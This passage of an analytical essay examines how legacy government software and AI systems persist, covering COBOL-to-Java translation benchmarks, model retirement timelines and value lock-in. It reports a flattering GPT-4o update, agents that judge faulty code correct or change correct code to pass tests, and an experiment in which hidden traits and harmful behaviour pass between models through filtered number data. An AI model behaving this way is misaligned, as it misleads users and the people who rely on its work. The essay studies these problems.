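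The ten COBOL programs make up a quarter of the total, so we can calculate the COBOL scores separately. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.65 per cent overall and 65.5 per cent on modern languages, so its COBOL score was 4 × 66.65 − 3 × 65.5, or about 70 per cent. The same calculation gives between 68 and 71 per cent for 17 of the top 20 models, although their scores on modern languages range from 36 to 70 per cent. Models that differ this much are unlikely to have such similar COBOL scores by chance. Perhaps most of them pass nearly all the tests on seven of the COBOL programs and none on the other three, in which case the tests, which Vals AI has since revised, may be partly at fault.

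The average score can also be high even when few translations are exact, and a payment program that passes 95 per cent of its tests isn't finished. Only one model, Claude Fable 5, fully reproduced any of the programs in modern languages, and it did so in 6 of 120 translations.

Mistakes in COBOL are particularly hard to notice because the program often keeps running. In *Legacy-Bench*, Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026) describe a payroll task in which an AI agent's code deducted $275 for health insurance instead of $125. The program ran normally and passed 24 of its 29 tests. In 97 per cent of failures across the benchmark, the agent treated its work as correct. Their company, Factory, sells a coding agent, and the models they tested in April 2026 are now out of date, but the same errors would be just as hard to notice if a newer model made them. *COBOL-Coder* (2026), which trained small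 models specially for COBOL, found a similar gap. About 98 per cent of the models' Java translations compiled, but at best 84 per cent passed their tests.

The work has become cheap. GPT-6.1 Sol took an hour and a half and cost about $6.50 for each of Vals AI's tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $46. The programs in these tasks are far smaller than a national benefit system, but at such prices an agency will probably spend much more on checking the new code than on writing it.

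No government appears to have published the cost and duration of a finished migration in which AI did most of the work. The US Air Force's conversion of its supply systems from COBOL to Java took almost three years and ended in 2018, well before current AI models existed. In 2025, the Social Security Administration planned to convert its code within months, but it later replaced that plan with one that will take years.

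### Why a faithful translation keeps the mistakes

These tests mostly treat the old program's behaviour as correct, as functional equivalence requires. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Lingamneni, 2026), AI agents run a COBOL program and its Java translation side by side and search for inputs that reach parts of the program earlier tests missed. When the search gets stuck, an analyser identifies the condition blocking it.

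Lingamneni tried this on three programs, the longest of which had 4,114 lines. On one that resembled real business software, the tests covered about 92 per cent of the branches, the alternative paths the program can take at each decision. The Java gave the same results as the COBOL in every accepted test. Wisconsin's unemployment system is about 2,000 times as long as the longest of these programs, so the method has not yet been tested on a whole benefit system.

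Tests cover only the inputs someone tries, whereas a mathematical proof would cover them all. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) considers proof impractical for COBOL-to-Java translation. No general method can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, and existing tools can't handle the differences between the two languages.

*IRONPROOF* (2026) avoids part of this problem. It translates COBOL into Python by fixed rules, then uses a solver to search for an input on which the two versions would differ. The solver either proves that there is none or returns an example, which an AI model can use to repair the translation. The proof applies to the researchers' representation of the COBOL, so a mistake in that representation could still go undetected.

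Even a perfect proof of equivalence would guarantee that every mistake in the old rules is still there. Suppose a law sets a weekly benefit at 55 per cent of a person's former weekly wage, rounded to the nearest dollar. COBOL normally drops any decimals that don't fit in the field for the result, unless the programmer adds the word `ROUNDED`. In 1978 the programmer left it out:

`COMPUTE BENEFIT = WAGE * 0.55`

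The agency now uses AI to move the program to Java. It follows a workflow that GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, describes for such projects. One agent extracts the business logic from the COBOL, another writes tests for that logic, and a third writes modern code that passes the tests. Four of the tests might look like this:

| Former weekly wage | 55% of the wage | Old program's answer, which the test expects | Answer the law requires |
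|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $220.00 | $220 | $220 |
| $462 | $254.10 | $254 | $254 |
| $618 | $339.90 | $339 | $340 |
| $703 | $386.65 | $386 | $387 |

A Java program that rounded as the law requires would fail the last two tests. The agent would treat the failures as a bug and change the program to drop the decimals, and all four tests would then pass.

If wages are spread evenly, about half of claimants lose a dollar a week. With 200,000 claimants, that comes to 5.2 million dollars a year, but no claimant loses enough to investigate. The 1978 rule is now in Java code from 2026, so an agency that searched for legacy systems by age or programming language would no longer find it.

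A wrong eligibility rule can survive in the same way. If a state took its test cases from the years when its software decided Medicaid eligibility for whole families at once, a translation that correctly renewed a child's coverage separately from the mother's would fail those tests.

Programmers still have good reasons to copy the mistakes at first. If they change the language and the rules together, they can't easily tell whether a difference in the output is a correction or a new fault. Correcting the rounding also raises questions that a programmer can't settle, such as whether the agency owes people arrears going back to 1978.

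A safer approach is to translate the program faithfully and then have people who haven't seen the code write a second set of tests from the statute. When the translation fails one of these tests, someone with authority decides what to do. The second step needs its own budget and date. Otherwise the agency may stop after the translation, because the old system is gone and the project looks finished.

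### Reading old rules without replacing them

AI can also explain an old program without translating it. In *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), Anthropic says modernisation stalled for years because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI reverses this. Anthropic sells this AI, but the first half of its claim fits what happened at the IRS, where code that nobody could easily explain outlasted several expensive attempts to replace it.

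*LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) tested this ability on 200 COBOL programs. AI models documented each program, and the benchmark checked their statements about its behaviour by running the original. Kalmantic Labs, where Nikita and Thiyagarajan work, reports overall scores of 86 to 92 per cent for five models, including general-purpose ones that are now well out of date.

Using the old program as the standard helps here. An accurate description of the rounding rule would show that the program drops the cents, and a lawyer could see at once that the statute requires something else.

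Even imperfect descriptions would save a lot of work. Suppose a program contains 950 lawful rules and 50 unlawful ones, and AI describes 90 per cent of each group correctly.

1. Lawyers read the descriptions and recognise 45 of the 50 unlawful rules.
2. The other five are misdescribed. At worst they all sound lawful, so the lawyers miss them.
3. Of the 950 lawful rules, 95 are misdescribed. At worst they all sound unlawful, so the lawyers query them too.
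4. That makes 140 queries, of which 45 are real faults.

Staff can answer many of these queries by running the old program on a suitable case. This would take much less work than having programmers study all 1,000 rules in COBOL, and staff would probably find faults that no claimant had ever reported.

The agency could then correct the rules without replacing the system. Fixing the rounding error takes one more word of COBOL. AI models have also become better at writing COBOL. OpenAI had models build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 programming languages, and 24matins reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 72 per cent of the tests in COBOL. That was its hardest language, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 26.8 per cent across all 20. If AI makes up for the shortage of COBOL programmers, some agencies will have less reason to replace their old systems, but the rules inside them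 may still become easier to change.

Making old code easier to understand could also help people outside the agency, if they can get the code. In Michigan, an advocate with a good AI model and the fraud software's code might have found within a day how the software averaged people's wages.

### Delays that AI leaves in place

Of the causes of delay described earlier, AI helps most with lost knowledge and the cost of writing code. Both affect the decision to replace a system. In the earlier example, replacement cost 100 million, brought gains of about 133 million, and would lose 400 million if the launch went badly, so it was worthwhile only if the risk of failure was below a little over 8 per cent. If writing the code accounts for 30 of the 100 million and AI cuts this to 3 million, the total cost falls to 73 million, and the office can accept a risk of up to (133 − 73)/400, or 15 per cent.

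A project with a 10 per cent risk would now go ahead. But AI may also change the risk. Better tests would lower it, while a hurried translation full of undetected errors could raise it above 15 per cent, making the cheaper project a worse idea than the expensive one was.

The remaining 70 million pays for things that a translator doesn't provide. Thomas (2026) argues in *Lost in Translation* that translating code is very different from modernising a platform. Thomas is an executive at IBM, which sells the mainframes that COBOL programs run on, and so has an incentive to stress the difficulty. But the IRS's record supports the point, because translating a program doesn't get the owners of dozens of connected systems ready on time. Officials who fear blame for a failed launch might also hesitate longer if no person had read the millions of lines of new code.

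AI can't supply information that nobody has collected. In early 2026, for example, even perfect code couldn't have checked Americans' overtime deductions against their wage forms, because the forms had no field for the amount.

Many changes also depend on a political decision. Faster code translation would not have settled the Dutch dispute over how to tax investments, and an AI model's explanation of Robodebt's code would have added little to the legal advice the Australian department already had.

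## What has lasted and what has been replaced in AI systems so far

Suppose the invented benefit office now rents a language model to read claimants' letters. With each letter, the office sends the model a prompt, a standing instruction that includes the words "add up income by the calendar month". The office can change models and keep the prompt, just as it could move from COBOL to Java and keep the monthly rule. Its AI infrastructure consists of the models, written specifications, prompts, data, interfaces and contracts it depends on, and these can differ in age as much as the layers of an old benefit system.

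### How long models stay in service

Suppliers publish the dates when they switch models off. The table uses Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Google's *Model versions*, with later updates from OpenAI and Google. It covers general-purpose text models, excluding previews. It counts service from the release date for Google's models and from the date in the model's name for Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which can be a few weeks before the public release.

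| Supplier | Models counted | Shortest service | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11, dated February 2024 to September 2025 | 12 months | 14 months | 25 months |
| Google | 12, released February 2024 to July 2025 | 12 months | 14 months | At least 16 months |
| OpenAI | 27, dated March 2023 to October 2025 | 14 months | 21 months | 40 months |

Every Anthropic and OpenAI model in the table has been shut down or has a shutdown date, the latest in January 2027. Three of Google's models were still running in October 2026. They had already passed the median age, so their final ages can't change the median.

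The federal systems that US agencies most want to modernise have a median age of 25 years. Their half-life, counted from 2019, is about eight years, which is still five to seven times the medians for AI systems.

The main reason is probably who decides when the system is shut down. A tax agency that owns its mainframe can run a program for as long as it can find staff and parts. An office that rents a model loses it when the supplier wants the computing capacity for a newer one. In May 2026 Anthropic was promising to keep Claude Opus 4.1 until at least 5 August, and it shut the model down that day. The medians don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. An office with its own copy could still be running it in 2050.

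Some recent models have been replaced much sooner. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and replaced it eight weeks later, on 8 October. Requests for the old model now go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An office that had tested the old model on its claimants' letters would now get answers from a model it had never tested, without changing its own software.

AI companies also give short notice, by government standards, before they retire a model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, although its own list shows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. By comparison, the IRS planned to run its new Java engine alongside the old one for most of a year before switching, and then wanted longer.

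### Prompts and interfaces

OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts on its platform. In June 2026 it announced that it would close this service on 30 November, and told customers to move the prompts into their own application code. The benefit office's instruction about calendar months would survive the closure, but it would be inside a program again. If several programs use the instruction, each may have its own copy, and someone will have to find them all when the law changes.

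But a prompt is much easier to read than COBOL, and its owner can change it quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Two days later it changed the system prompt, the instruction that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Correcting the problem for hundreds of millions of people took about four days in all. OpenAI could do this because it controlled both the prompt and the model, and the old version was still available.

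Interfaces have a mixed record. OpenAI gave developers a year's notice before it closed its Assistants API, a way of building AI assistants, in August 2026. On 6 May 2026, Google announced a new format for replies from its Interactions API and planned to remove the old format 33 days later. In September, it renamed most of the tools that one of its agents uses to read and edit files, and gave developers 18 days before the old agent closed. Developers had been setting the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, since the days of GPT-3, but Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects requests that set it.

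The Chat Completions format, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, has lasted better. OpenAI lists no shutdown date for it, and both Google and Anthropic accept requests in much the same format so that customers can switch to them easily. This fits Forethought's expectation that a format becomes hard to change once many products depend on it. But AI also makes changing easier. OpenAI tells developers to ask its coding agent, Codex, to move their projects to the replacement model, which programmers at each affected company would once have had to do themselves.

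### Written specifications

OpenAI published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024 and revised it at least five times by the end of 2025. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from May 2023, listed principles taken partly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a long essay that relies more on judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* quotes Anthropic's explanation that rules "fail to anticipate every situation". Hildebrandt makes a similar complaint about law written as code.

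Some ideas survived these revisions. OpenAI's document still puts the company's own rules ahead of developers' instructions, and developers' instructions ahead of users'. Anthropic's researchers were already aiming for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in 2021, and the 2026 essay sets out much the same goals. The most likely explanation is that the people in charge still want these things, as with tax codes that have required income tax withholding for generations.

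A revised document doesn't prove that behaviour has changed. Its date gives only the start of the delay between the revision and any change in behaviour. To measure that delay, someone would have to pick a rule the company reversed and test each later model for the old behaviour.

### Tests, training data and inherited traits

Tests often stay in use longer than the models they measure. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) compares five models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, partly on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 2020, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems from 2021. OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, but anyone can still run the tests. When OpenAI announced the closure of its evaluation platform in 2026, it told customers how to move to another tool, Promptfoo.

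An office's private tests can preserve a rule in the same way. If the benefit office keeps 500 letters with the answers its staff considered right in 2026, it will probably use them to choose every later model. A model that applies the law correctly where the staff misread it will lose marks, like the Java program that rounded benefits as the law required.

Training data are harder to date, because the leading companies publish little about what they use. In the clearest cases of inheritance, a company deliberately trains one model on another's output. For example, in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released six smaller models trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its larger R1 model.

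Cloud, Le and colleagues tested whether a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), they told GPT-4.1 nano in a prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a model without the owl prompt had no such effect.

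The next experiment used a model that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions because it had earlier been trained on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Copies trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers almost 10 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent for the comparison models.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points. A trait could therefore pass easily between versions built on the same base model but be lost when a company trains a new base from scratch, although the new base may also learn from text that older models wrote. The experiments give good reason to doubt that filtering data is enough to remove a trait. They didn't test whether the trait would survive further training aimed at removing it, which a company would try if it knew the trait was there.

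### Users who want to keep the old model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. Many users were attached to the old model's manner and protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The protest delayed the change by six months, until OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI said then that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though at ChatGPT's size that is hundreds of thousands of people.

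Developers kept access for longer. In February 2026, OpenAI closed the version that matched ChatGPT's. It closed the original May 2024 version in October 2026, and the last two versions are due to close in January 2027.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that users' campaign against retiring the model was a sign of the problem, because they resisted only after it had become so good at pleasing them. If so, a company that trains a model to be liked could create resistance to its own later corrections. But people also protest when a supermarket stops selling a favourite food, so the campaign doesn't prove that the attachment was harmful.

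Google has postponed closing Gemini 2.5 Pro for longer. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed June 2026 as the earliest closing date. Google later moved this to October, and in September said it would keep the model "until further notice" for people who already used it. Users in the developer forum thread *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* had asked Google to keep it, some because their work relied on it and some because newer models lacked a free search feature. Google hasn't said whether such requests affected its decision. The extension may not cover everyone, as a user pointed out in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*. Google's business platform listed an October 2026 closing date for that model, while its developer platform listed none.

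### The Pentagon and Claude

The Pentagon wanted to stop using Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop these limits. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Most had to stop at once, but the Defense Department had six months.

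The department needed the time because Claude was then the only model of its kind in use on its classified networks, where it ran inside other companies' software. A replacement needed security approval and new connections to that software. In March an internal memo allowed exceptions to the deadline for essential operations with no workable alternative.

Six months is three times the notice Anthropic gives its ordinary customers, but very short for a department that still manages contracts with a system more than 60 years old. The deadline shows how quickly officials wanted Claude removed, but not how long it took to replace. Anthropic also challenged the government's actions in court, so any work still running on Claude after the deadline could have continued for legal or technical reasons.

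The disputed rule was a contract term, so no programmer could have edited it. The department chose to replace the whole system because the supplier wouldn't change that term. A government that writes its own COBOL doesn't have this problem, since nobody outside can forbid it to change the program.

### Rules that keep switching possible

In an April 2025 memo, M-25-22, the White House budget office told US agencies to write AI contracts that avoid dependence on one company, for example by requiring that data and models can be moved and that the supplier passes on what it has learned. The memo applies to new purchases from about October 2025, which means many older contracts lack these protections.

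The European Union's Data Act has applied since September 2025 and covers cloud services, which probably include most rented AI models. A supplier can't demand more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days isn't feasible. From 12 January 2027, it can't charge for switching.

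The act also requires suppliers of basic computing and storage to take reasonable steps to help a departing customer get equivalent results from the new service, which it calls functional equivalence. For other services it mainly requires open interfaces and data that customers can export. This seems sensible, because no supplier can make a rival's language model give the same answers as its own. Customers therefore still have to test the new service themselves, which in government projects often takes longer than moving the data.

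But if the benefit office can export its prompts and test letters in an afternoon, its monthly accounting period will carry over to the new supplier with them.

### A model of reliance that is hard to reverse

Rules about contracts are of little use if nobody in the office can do the work without AI. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses a mathematical model to study when people who rely on AI would go back to working without it.

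1. Each person works either alone or with AI. Work done alone is worth the person's skill, *s*, which runs from 0 to 1. Work done with AI is worth *b* for everybody.
2. The skill of people who work alone rises towards 1, and the skill of people who use AI falls towards 0.
3. From time to time each person looks at somebody else chosen at random. If that person works the other way, the first copies them with probability 1/2 + 0.4 × (the other's payoff − their own).

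Suppose AI-assisted work is worth 0.6. In an office of experts with skill 1, an expert who meets an AI user copies them with probability 0.34, while the AI user copies the expert with probability 0.66. AI use dies out, and everyone keeps producing work worth 1.

Now suppose everyone in the office has used AI for years and has no skill left. Someone who stops using it produces work worth nothing at first, so a colleague who looks at them copies them with a probability of only 0.26. The person who stopped is much more likely to copy the colleague and go back to AI. In Lambiotte's standard case, regaining a skill of 0.6 takes about four and a half rounds of these comparisons, and only about 6 per cent of people would hold out that long. The office keeps using AI and produces work worth 0.6, although it would do better if everyone relearned the job.

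In this standard case, experts adopt AI only if *b* is above 1, and dependent users return only if *b* falls below about 0.32. Between those values, the office stays as it is. The lower threshold rises to 0.49 if people relearn twice as fast. How fast they forget doesn't affect that threshold, but with faster forgetting, fewer AI users are enough to tip a mixed office into dependence.

Offices with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can end up in opposite states depending on who has the skill, because the skill of someone still working alone has about three times the influence of an AI user's skill.

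Lambiotte then lets people occasionally switch at random and temporarily raises the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. If the increase lasts more than about 16 rounds, most people stay with AI after it ends. If people reconsider once a week, 16 rounds is about four months.

This model resembles Arthur's model of competing technologies, except that the obstacle to switching is within the user. It makes the strong assumptions that people copy what they see and never think ahead, and that no manager can order them to practise. It also assumes that AI-assisted work is worth the same whatever the user knows, but a caseworker who understands benefit law is more likely to notice an AI's mistake. *Why do we need social singularity?* similarly objects that scenarios of gradual dependence on AI include the feedback that deepens dependence but leave out organised resistance.

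Other models from 2026 also produce traps, through different mechanisms. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, people adjust how much they rely on AI based on recent results, and small early differences in skill can lead to very different outcomes. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that accepting AI output unchecked can make sense for each person but lower standards for everyone, unless institutions impose rules about checking.

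The data support the first half of the story, that skills fade. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower than others on a later exam without it. The loss disappeared when the AI gave hints instead of answers. They also cite a 21 per cent fall in the rate at which experienced doctors found growths during colonoscopies when AI was removed after 12 weeks of use.

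Park and colleagues fitted their own model of dependence to these results, but they gave each observed decline its own rate of forgetting, which guaranteed a good fit. Their model also closely matches school mathematics scores in 15 countries, with internet access as the measure of how much people delegate to technology. Those scores end in 2022, before most pupils had used a chatbot.

The second half, that people can't easily go back, has much less support. Lambiotte's lower threshold depends on how fast people relearn, and none of these studies followed people for months after they stopped using AI to see how quickly their skill returned. Without that evidence, the model is a poor basis for predicting permanent dependence, though it does give a good reason to keep some staff in practice. Park and colleagues' simulations support the same precaution, since reserving 20 per cent of tasks for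 people working without AI left them with almost twice as much skill as in the baseline case.

### A model of AI slowing changes in social norms

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, is about values instead of skills. It models a society in which every person has an AI assistant that learns what they value and nudges them back towards it. The simplest version of the model tracks three things: the person's values *V*, the assistant's estimate of those values *M*, and the values *E* that would suit present conditions, which keep changing.

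- The assistant updates its picture at a rate λ, so *M* moves towards *V*.
- The person learns from experience at a rate *w*, so *V* moves towards *E*.
- The assistant influences the person with strength α, so *V* is also pulled back towards *M*, which is always slightly out of date.

If conditions change at a steady speed, the person ends up behind them by

(1/*w*) × (1 + α/λ)

steps of time. The paper's default values are *w* = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1. Without an assistant, the person is 1/0.05 = 20 steps behind. With one, the delay doubles to 40 steps. If the assistant learned four times as fast, it would be only 25.

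This is a delay, like the six years the invented office took to count income by the week. The person's values still change as fast as conditions do, only later. A sudden shock also causes only a delay. The paper describes people with strongly influential assistants (α = 0.5) as trapped after a large shock, but that simulation stopped 120 steps later. In the simple equations, with default values for everything else, about 37 per cent of the gap remains at that point, compared with 6 per cent for people with less influential assistants (α = 0.1). In both cases the gap keeps closing until it vanishes.

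The result is more worrying when institutions take their lead from the public. The paper adds a rate κ at which institutions move towards people's average values. The speed of change in society is then

(speed of outside change) / (1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)).

If κ equals *w*, society changes at half the speed of outside conditions without AI and at a third of that speed with it, so the gap between society and those conditions grows for as long as they keep changing. Oddly, more responsive institutions make society change more slowly in this model, because institutions only follow people who lag behind current conditions. In practice, a court or legislature can move first, as the Dutch Supreme Court did when it rejected the tax on assumed returns.

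The model assumes that people ought to follow every shift in conditions. The paper calls this a serious limitation, since an assistant that reminded people of their earlier values might protect them during an assault on human rights. The model also assumes that everybody has an assistant and that nobody dies or is born, although young people replacing old ones is one of the main ways norms change.

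The researchers didn't fit the model to data, and a "step" has no fixed length, so 20 extra steps could mean weeks or decades. They cite evidence that AI can influence opinions, including an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. But that AI moved people away from their existing beliefs, while the assistant in the model pulls people back towards theirs.

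## Whether decades of persistence support claims about centuries

The oldest government software still in use is about sixty years old, whereas writers on value lock-in talk about centuries and sometimes millions of years. To extrapolate that far, we have to assume something about how a system's chance of replacement changes with age, and two common assumptions give very different answers.

### Two extrapolations

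Take a program that is 60 years old and ask how likely it is to last another 100 years. The simpler assumption is that the replacement rate stays constant. If half the systems go every *h* years, the chance of lasting another *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). GAO's ten most critical systems had an estimated half-life of about 11 years, which gives

(1/2)^(100/11) = (1/2)^9.09 = 0.0018,

or about 0.2 per cent. The program's age makes no difference, so a system launched last year would have the same chance.

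The other assumption is that things which have lasted a long time will probably last longer, a pattern known as the Lindy effect. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the example of two books, one in print for three years and the other for three hundred, and asks which will go out of print first. The physicist J. Richard Gott turned this intuition into a formula:

1. Suppose we are looking at the program at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that is already over is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
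2. If it lasts another 100 years, its whole life will be at least 160 years, so the share already over is at most 60/160.
3. The chance of that is 60/160, or 37.5 per cent.

This is about 200 times the first answer. Gott's rule makes the *median* remaining life equal to the present age. An older version by the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot makes the *average* equal to it instead, which means squaring the fraction. The writer Nassim Taleb has suggested that a thing's sturdiness might vary at random until it falls too low for the thing to survive, which would mean taking the fraction's square root.

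| Assumption | Chance of another 100 years | Chance of another million years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, half-life 11 years | 0.2% | A decimal point followed by more than 27,000 zeros |
| Average remaining life equals age | 14% | 1 in 280 million |
| Median remaining life equals age (Gott) | 37.5% | 1 in 17,000 |
| Sturdiness wanders at random | 61% | 1 in 130 |

Gott's argument works only while we don't know the program's age, as the physicist Caves (2008) points out in *Predicting future duration from present age*. Once we know that the program is 60 years old, its prospects depend on how long such programs tend to last, and it no longer matters that we observed it at a random moment. To get Gott's answer, we have to assume from the start that the chance of a program lasting beyond *T* years is proportional to 1/*T*. A 60-year-old program's chance of reaching 160 is then (1/160)/(1/60),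 which is 60/160.

Caves would make that assumption only about things with no identifiable time scale. In 1999 he offered Gott a bet of 1,000 dollars on each of six elderly dogs, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age at the time. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died. Although software doesn't age like a dog, it also has time scales, such as a programmer's career or how long a supplier supports a machine. Most of these are much shorter than a century, which suggests that 37.5 per cent is too high.

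Gott's rule gives a 95 per cent chance that something will last for another 1/39 to 39 times its present age. It has done well in one kind of test. Of 44 New York plays running on the day Gott published, 42 had closed by 2016, all of them within that range. But the range is enormous, running from about 18 months to 2,340 years for the 60-year-old program.

Ord reaches Gott's number by a better route. Suppose each system has a constant replacement rate, but the rates differ from system to system and are spread evenly between zero and some maximum *K*. The share of systems that last *t* years is then

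*S*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*).

When *Kt* is large, this is almost exactly 1/(*Kt*), so the chance that a 60-year-old system reaches 160 years is again 60/160. Systems with high rates disappear first, as badly written lines of code may do, but no individual system becomes sturdier with age.

The two extrapolations differ mainly in how much uncertainty they allow in the rate. The 0.2 per cent chance of lasting another century is calculated as if the 11-year half-life were certain. But ten systems are too few to rule out a half-life of 50 years, which would raise the chance to 25 per cent.

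### Why sixty years of data can't settle it

Under Gott's rule, a system's yearly risk of replacement is one divided by its age, so a 30-year-old system has a risk of about 3 per cent. If the risk is instead constant, it is about 6 per cent a year. The estimated rate for federal systems at least 20 years old was 6 per cent, with a confidence interval of 3 to 11 per cent, which roughly covers both figures.

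More data of the same kind would narrow that interval but wouldn't tell us much about the distant future. If a government launched 60 systems, their yearly replacement rates might be spread evenly from 0 to 20 per cent, or from 1 to 20 per cent. In the second case, even the most durable system would face at least a 1 per cent risk of being replaced each year.

| | Rates from 0 to 20% | Rates from 1 to 20% |
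|---|---|---|
| Systems still running after 20 years | 15 | 13 |
| Systems still running after 60 years | 5 | 3 |
| Chance that a 60-year-old system lasts another 100 years | 37.5% | 14% |
| Chance that it lasts another 1,000 years | 6% | 1 in 390,000 |

Someone who watched all 60 systems for 60 years could easily, by luck, see five survivors in the second version or three in the first. Yet a survivor's chance of lasting another thousand years differs between the two versions by a factor of more than 20,000. Ord shows that the Lindy effect eventually fades if every member of the group faces at least some fixed risk. Finding out whether old software faces such a risk would take centuries.

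Both extrapolations also start from a system's age. Unlike a revision delay, age doesn't show whether anyone tried to change the system. Most of the revision delays in the tax and benefit cases were between a few days and about a year, so a forecast based on them would be much shorter than either extrapolation.

### How AGI could preserve values

*AGI and Lock-in* argues, in three main steps, that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions far more stable than old ones. It doesn't extrapolate from old institutions, and it mostly leaves aside how likely anyone is to build the more stable ones.

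The first is exact copying. Errors occasionally occur in stored data, but an institution can keep several copies and restore the version that most of them share. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of a particular error between checks, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping copies in different places also protects against fires and earthquakes.

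We can already copy old software perfectly. We could copy the invented benefit program for a thousand years, and it would still compare monthly income with 1,200. But agencies lose the knowledge of why the code is there and how to apply it to new cases.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could also store that knowledge in an AI system that had spent a long time discussing unusual cases with the founders. Centuries later, officials could ask it whether some new kind of payment counted as income. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. With the old program, somebody has to amend the rule whenever a new kind of income appears, and can reconsider it then. An AI interpreter would make many of those amendments unnecessary, leaving fewer chances to reconsider the rule.

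The second step is to stop the AI's goals from drifting. An AI system that runs an institution has to keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning might change them. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. It could have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, or put a hard question to several fresh copies that hear the evidence in different orders. If some subject kept causing disagreement among the copies, the institution could forbid the AI systems to think about it.

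An agency can also reset a COBOL program by restoring a backup, but that doesn't bring back the staff who ran the program, and their successors may understand the rule differently or want to change it. If AI did all the work, that source of change would disappear. COBOL programs also don't learn, so they have no drift to correct, and we can't infer from their record whether resets would work on a system that does learn. A majority vote among copies removes random differences between them, but it doesn't help if they all learn the same fact and shift in the same direction. A less informed supervisor might notice the shift, but would have trouble telling drift from a sensible response to the new fact.

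Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that software is already immortal, yet its values often change and it constantly rots. Firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, and their values change too. This is a good argument against inferring stable values from immortality alone. But software often rots because the world changes while the program stays the same. An institution that could prevent the world from changing would largely avoid this problem, and *AGI and Lock-in* makes its most confident claims about a civilisation that stays on Earth and stagnates.

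The institution needs the third step, defence against interference, to keep the world from changing. The paper describes a hypothetical institution with uncontested military and economic power, whose AI systems do every essential job, so that no strike or mutiny can stop it. These systems also watch everyone else closely enough to prevent rivals from arming themselves or leaving for space. The paper argues that even assigning one human-level AI to watch each person would eventually use only a small share of the economy's output.

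Old software offers almost no comparison here. Outsiders such as courts and auditors helped end Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's automatic fraud findings, and the people defending those rules could not dismiss the courts.

Finnveden and colleagues find the arguments about copying and defence solid but are less sure about aligning AI systems and preventing drift. Leaving aside possible encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years.

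### Lock-in escape velocity

A group that wanted lasting power wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines world government leaders who can probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Lock-in may therefore become irreversible long before anyone has the means to hold power indefinitely.

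To see why the lengthening periods matter, suppose the leaders have a 10 per cent risk of losing power in the first ten years.

- If the risk stays at 10 per cent for every ten years, they would have to survive 100,000 such periods to last a million years. The chance is 0.9^100,000, which is effectively zero.
- If each period is twice as long as the one before but still carries a 10 per cent risk, 17 periods cover more than a million years. The chance is 0.9^17, or about 17 per cent.
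- If the risk also halves with each period, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 and so on, the chance of surviving never falls below about 81 per cent, however long we wait.

Under Gott's rule, something has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each doubling of its age. Lock-in escape velocity would explain this kind of persistence, which the rule only assumes.

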